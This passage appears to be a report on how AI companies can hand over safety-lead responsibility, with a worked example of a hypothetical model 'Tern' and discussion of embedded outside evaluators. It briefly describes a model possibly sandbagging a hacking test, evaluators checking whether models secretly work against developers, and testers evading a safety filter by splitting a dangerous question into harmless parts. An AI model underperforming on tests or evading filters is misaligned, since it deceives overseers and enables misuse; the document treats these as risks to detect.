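It may also be hard to find a reviewer. Few people understand frontier models well enough, and many of those at the company will have worked on Tern. The leads of other models are the obvious candidates, but each has a reason to be lenient if Tern's lead will be reviewing their model next month. A reviewer from outside the company would reduce this problem but would have more to learn.

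For most decisions the lead's knowledge of Tern is worth having, and the reviewer can act as a check on it. But if a serious incident raises the question of whether the lead was wrong to approve an earlier gate, the reviewer should decide, and the lead should only give evidence.

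## How can responsibility change hands without losing what was known?

A company can keep much of what a departing safety lead knows if the lead passes on doubts and unfinished work as well as results, and if somebody else who knows the model stays. The best evidence that a structured handover reduces mistakes comes from hospitals. British financial rules give the clearest account of what a successor needs to know.

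### Structured handovers between hospital doctors

I-PASS is a set format that doctors use to hand over patients at the end of a shift. The outgoing doctor states how ill the patient is, summarises the case, lists what remains to be done, and explains what might go wrong and how to respond. The incoming doctor then repeats the main points back.

In a trial published in 2014, Amy Starmer and colleagues introduced I-PASS at nine programmes that train children's doctors in the United States and Canada, taught the doctors to use it, and had senior staff observe handovers. They compared 10,740 patient admissions from before and after the change. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell by 30%, as *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* reports.

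The trial had no control group of hospitals, so other changes in those months could explain part of the improvement. However, harm that the researchers judged unpreventable hardly changed, which counts against the idea that the later patients were simply less ill. The trial cannot show which part of the package helped most.

Later results are more mixed. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 electronic handovers from before I-PASS was introduced and up to 18 months afterwards. Eight of nine measures of handover quality improved, but readmissions, urinary infections and blood clots in the legs or lungs did not change significantly. These outcomes have many causes besides poor handovers, so a real benefit could have been too small to detect.

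Getting staff to keep using the format is also difficult. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* cites a 2016 study in which an electronic form raised trainees' compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* leaves open whether experienced doctors will stick to I-PASS. This matters for AI companies because their safety leads are senior people with their own ways of working.

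The format would work well for handing over an AI model. Tern's outgoing lead could start with the risk closest to its limit, then list the unfinished tests and say what should stop the release. Having the incoming lead repeat the points back may be especially useful, because the outgoing lead can correct misunderstandings on the spot. The size of the effect in medicine doesn't carry over, because doctors practise handovers every day and a safety lead may do only one. An AI company could get some practice by doing a handover each time the lead goes on holiday.

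### What British financial firms must pass on

The UK's Senior Managers regime covers banks, large insurers and some other financial firms. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which shows the regulator which parts of the business they manage. The firm also keeps a map of everyone's responsibilities. According to *SYSC 25 Senior managers and certification regime*, part of the Financial Conduct Authority's rulebook, the map helps the regulator see who is accountable if something goes wrong.

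The law firm Doyle Clayton explains in *How senior management in regulated finance can comply with dual regulation* that the regulator can take action against a senior manager over misconduct in their part of the business. The regulator must show that the misconduct happened while the manager was responsible and that they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Managers remain liable for their own time in the post after they leave, as TSB's former chief information officer did. A successor is not liable for what happened earlier but must deal properly with any problem that continues.

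This division leaves a gap if the successor never hears about the problem. The rules in the FCA's *SYSC 25.9 Handover procedures and material* are meant to close it. By the day a new manager starts, a firm must have taken all reasonable steps to give the manager and the people who supervise them the information they could reasonably expect to need. The rule also applies when someone stays but their responsibilities change. At an AI company, a similar rule would cover reorganisations in which nobody resigns.

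Under the FCA's guidance, handover material should cover unresolved or possible breaches and any open concerns from regulators. It should also identify what to deal with first and include "judgement and opinion, not just facts and figures". The predecessor should contribute, perhaps by writing a "handover certificate". The TSB officer's one-paragraph assurance about the new platform would fall well short of this guidance.

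The FCA accepts that a handover certificate will sometimes be impractical, such as when a manager dies, falls ill or walks out. *SMCR Handover Procedures, Living Will* (2019), from the financial industry body TISA, describes the usual precaution, a "living will" in which managers keep a current account of the issues they are handling. Deloitte (2020) found that firms typically updated handover material every quarter. An AI company that releases a model every two months would need to update this material at each gate and after any worrying test result.

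A financial regulator can fine a firm that ignores these rules, but an AI company that wrote similar rules would have to enforce them itself. Its board could at least refuse to consider a release until it had seen the handover note.

### Letters that say who owns a project

The British government writes to the senior responsible owner of each major project and publishes the letter. According to the Valuation Office Agency (2023), these letters state the appointment date, what the project must deliver, what the owner is responsible for and how long the role should last. The Ministry of Justice describes the letter as the formal record of the owner's personal accountability to Parliament.

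The government extended this system in 2026. Government Project Delivery, which sets the rules, says letters issued from 1 April for "Departmental Major Projects", a category outside the main government portfolio, must also be public. The UK government's *Progress on major project action plan* (2026) reports that the letters now include stronger requirements to evaluate whether a project worked. In the main portfolio, the programme director, who works under the owner, also gets a letter, so two people have defined responsibilities for the same project, and one may still be there when the other leaves.

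Written confirmation of an appointment can come long after the appointment takes effect. *Appointment as Senior Responsible Owner for the Service Modernisation Programme* (Schofield and Singh, 2026) confirmed on 30 June 2026 an appointment that took effect in April 2025. *Appointment as Senior Responsible Owner for the Geological Disposal Facility (GDF)* (Maxwell, Peattie and Wood, 2026) was written more than five months after the start date. Both owners may have had earlier instructions, but an AI company that took 14 months to confirm who was responsible could finish two models in that time.

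In May 2026 the Cabinet Office took down a published letter because its project was below the £100 million threshold for publication. A company should keep its past letters so that anyone investigating an old decision can find out who was in charge at the time.

For Tern, a letter could name the lead and deputy, list the gates they cover and state whether the lead can refuse a release. The board should receive it before the lead starts. Including an expected end date would help the company plan a handover, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to stay.

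### People who stay and people who can be reached

An overlap, in which the old and new leads work side by side, preserves knowledge that nobody thought to write down. When a test looks odd, the newcomer can ask why. An overlap works best if it includes a release gate, because the newcomer then sees how the old lead weighs conflicting evidence. It fails if the old lead has lost interest, or if each thinks the other is in charge. It may be impossible if the old lead is joining a competitor and the company cuts off their access the day they resign.

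If the lead leaves suddenly, a deputy who stays can cover for them. The deputy has to attend the gates and see the original test results, or they will know only what the lead chose to tell them. If the lead and deputy each stay for 24 months on average and leave independently, the chance that both leave during a six-month model cycle is about 5%. A reorganisation could still move both at once. A deputy who has worked closely with the lead may also share the lead's mistakes.

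A tenure agreement commits the lead to stay until a named gate, as the US military has tried to do with its programme managers. It cannot prevent illness, and a lead who has already disengaged may not do the job well. The company could also pay a former lead to answer questions for three months after leaving, whether it releases the model or cancels it. This would keep the lead's knowledge available without forcing them to stay, but a competitor that hires the lead might not allow it.

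### What to write down

A useful decision record includes the date, the model version, the evidence, who decided, who disagreed and what would have changed the decision. Unlike a list of approvals, it preserves objections. People who disagree should write their own entries, because a manager's summary can easily turn "I think this test is invalid" into "some questions remain about the test". The record fails if staff write it mainly to protect themselves, or if it grows so long that a new lead cannot tell what matters.

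A written safety case preserves the reasoning that links test results to the decision. The main claim in Tern's safety case might be that the model will not give meaningful help to someone making a biological weapon. Two narrower claims would support it, that Tern lacks some of the relevant knowledge and that a filter blocks requests for the rest. Each would be recorded with its test results and assumptions. If the filter later fails a test, a new lead can see which part of the argument no longer holds.

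Assumptions are often the weak point of a safety argument. Boeing's safety case for the 737 MAX, for example, assumed that pilots would respond much faster than a test pilot had in a simulator. A newcomer with both the argument and the simulator result could have spotted the conflict. But people usually write a safety argument to show that something is safe, so they may leave out results that don't fit. An AI system's safety argument also goes out of date whenever someone retrains the model or changes a safeguard.

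### Accepting or reopening earlier approvals

A new lead could be required to review every earlier sign-off that still matters and either accept or reopen it by a fixed date. The original approver would still answer for giving the approval, while the new lead would answer for relying on it. This is fairer than making the new lead responsible for everything on arrival, and it stops them from later claiming that an old decision had nothing to do with them.

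The rule fails if the new lead accepts all the earlier approvals in an afternoon, and it could cause long delays if a nervous lead reopened them all. The predecessor's doubts make it much easier to choose which ones to re-examine. Suppose there are 40 earlier approvals, two of them are wrong, and the new lead has time to re-examine ten. If the new lead picks ten at random, the chance of including at least one wrong approval is 44%. If the old lead lists the ten that seem weakest, and each wrong approval has an independent 80% chance of being on the list, the chance rises to 96%.

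### Outsiders as a source of continuity

After Tern's safety lead leaves, outside evaluators who work inside the company might still remember what happened at earlier gates. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR this kind of position. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to narrow the gap between what outsiders and the company know about its systems.

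The six have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto their findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

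If Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Officer, the METR team could tell the successor which concerns it had raised and what the previous officer had done about them. But METR would also need its own handovers, because the team's knowledge is concentrated in a few people. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

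OpenAI's arrangements are narrower and mostly shorter. The company named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The main terms below come from OpenAI and the assessors, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of these terms.

| Assessor | Subject | Length | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, with six people | Needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence to publish what staff say |
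| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not stated | Covers one run; a broader check of monitoring is not yet settled |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for 2027 | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Not stated | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

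In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside assessors "employee-like access". Critics say the access they have falls well short of that. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have no access to the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships. OpenAI also approves the members of the assessors' teams in many cases, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

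These limits are particularly awkward when a safety lead leaves. A lead's private doubts tend to come up in conversation, and Apollo could publish them only if OpenAI confirmed them or Apollo found separate evidence. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of its work as essential to the agreement.

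Time is a bigger problem. An assessor who stays for only six weeks or four months of a six-month model cycle could easily leave before the lead does. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate concerns. Two such reports during Tern's development would give a new lead an account of the model written by someone other than the old lead.

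The later part of Transluce's work may help most with release gates, because OpenAI plans to show Transluce how test results affect release decisions. Mowshowitz points out that none of the first four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

Companies also have reasons to limit the knowledge evaluators take to other developers. Anthropic and OpenAI discussed stopping people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Such a rule would protect trade secrets and might keep evaluators with one company for longer, but they would see less of how other developers handle the same problem.

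Outsiders cannot replace the accountable person. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that embedded evaluators "do not reduce our accountability". Evaluators could also lose some independence if the company relies on them to remember what its staff knew. An evaluator who advises Tern's new lead on what to do will later have to judge the result. It would be safer for evaluators to give the new lead their findings and open questions, and leave the decision to the company.

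### A handover three weeks before release

Suppose Ruth, Tern's safety lead, resigns on a Monday (day 1) and will leave that Friday. The company plans to release Tern three weeks after she resigns, on day 22. Her deputy, Daniel, is staying. The chief executive decides whether to release but needs the board's approval to overrule a refusal by the safety lead.

Two evaluations are unfinished. Tern has attempted 60 of the 100 tasks in a hacking test, which needs five more working days. Outside testers are trying to get round the filter that blocks dangerous biology questions, and they need ten more. Peter, an engineer, thinks Tern may recognise the hacking test and hold back. His objection is unresolved; Ruth meant to look into it but never did.

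On day 2 the chief executive appoints Helen, who has led safety work on another model. By Friday, Ruth has given her:

- the 12 earlier approvals that still matter, with the version of Tern that each one covered
- the original results from both tests, including runs that crashed
- Peter's objection, in his own words
- a list of what worries Ruth most, with the biology filter at the top
- control of the safety alerts, the power to pause Tern inside the company, and contacts at the outside evaluators

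Helen then explains the situation back to Ruth, with Daniel and Peter present. She counts four hacking tasks as failures by Tern. Ruth corrects her. The tools had crashed, so staff need to run those tasks again.

| Period | Accountable safety lead | Who can stop the release | Who can give safety sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 to 5 pm on day 5 | Ruth | Ruth or Daniel | Nobody |
| 5 pm on day 5 until Helen finishes reviewing the earlier approvals | Helen | Helen or Daniel | Nobody |
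| After that review, due by day 12 | Helen | Helen or Daniel | Helen |

Somebody can stop Tern at every moment, including the first weekend. Ruth can refuse during her last week but cannot approve, because she is less likely to have to answer for the result. Helen can refuse as soon as she takes over, but she has to know more before she can approve.

Helen accepts 11 of the 12 earlier approvals. She reopens one because staff ran an automated biology test before Tern's last round of training. Repeating it takes one night, and the result is still well within the limit. A new lead may as well rerun a test this quick. Slower tests need repeating only if the model or safeguard has changed, or if someone has a specific reason to doubt the result.

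The hacking test finishes on day 5. Tern solves 18 of the 100 tasks, far below the company's limit of 50. To address Peter's objection, Helen asks him to help disguise 40 of the tasks as ordinary work. The disguised tasks take four working days to prepare and three to run, so the results arrive on day 16. Tern solves nine of the 40, up from seven of the same tasks in the first test.

With a sample this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 38%, which is still below the limit. Helen writes a reply to Peter, and both documents stay in the record. He doesn't have to agree, and he can still take his concern to someone above her. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, for example, has a separate category for AI safety concerns and prohibits retaliation. If Tern had solved 16 of the disguised tasks, the interval would have been about 26% to 55%. Helen could not have ruled out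 that Tern exceeded the limit, and the release would have had to wait for more tests.

The biology filter causes the delay. On day 12 the testers report that they can get past it by splitting a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts. Engineers need three working days to repair it, until day 17, and the testers need another four to try the new version. They finish on day 23, which is after the planned release. Helen and the chief executive want two days to read the results, so the company moves the release to the following Monday, day 29. It announces the new date on day 12, when the delay becomes unavoidable. Waiting until the last weekend would put everyone under pressure to shorten the test.

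The repair makes the old filter results out of date, but the hacking results still count because nobody has changed the model itself. If the filter had passed, Tern could have kept its original date, with three working days to spare after the disguised test.

The date would also have had to move if Helen had not finished reviewing the earlier approvals, or if nobody with authority had answered Peter. If Ruth had left on day 1, Helen would have had only Daniel and Ruth's latest notes to rely on, and could reasonably have asked for another week.

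### Signs that a handover has failed

Some failures are visible within days, while there is still time to call the former lead:

- The list of open concerns gets shorter on the day of the handover, although nobody has produced new evidence. If the old lead had 40 and the new one has 33, somebody should be able to explain the other seven.
- Safety alerts still go to the person who left, or two people each believe that the other is dealing with them.
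- Engineers keep asking the deputy for decisions because they don't know what the new lead can decide.
- The new lead can repeat the conclusion of a test but cannot say which version of the model staff tested, or what result would have stopped the release.
- The new lead accepts every earlier approval without asking for any original results.
- Someone who raised an objection has heard nothing from the new lead.
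- The release date stays the same after a safeguard changes, and nobody can say when the new version will go through its tests.
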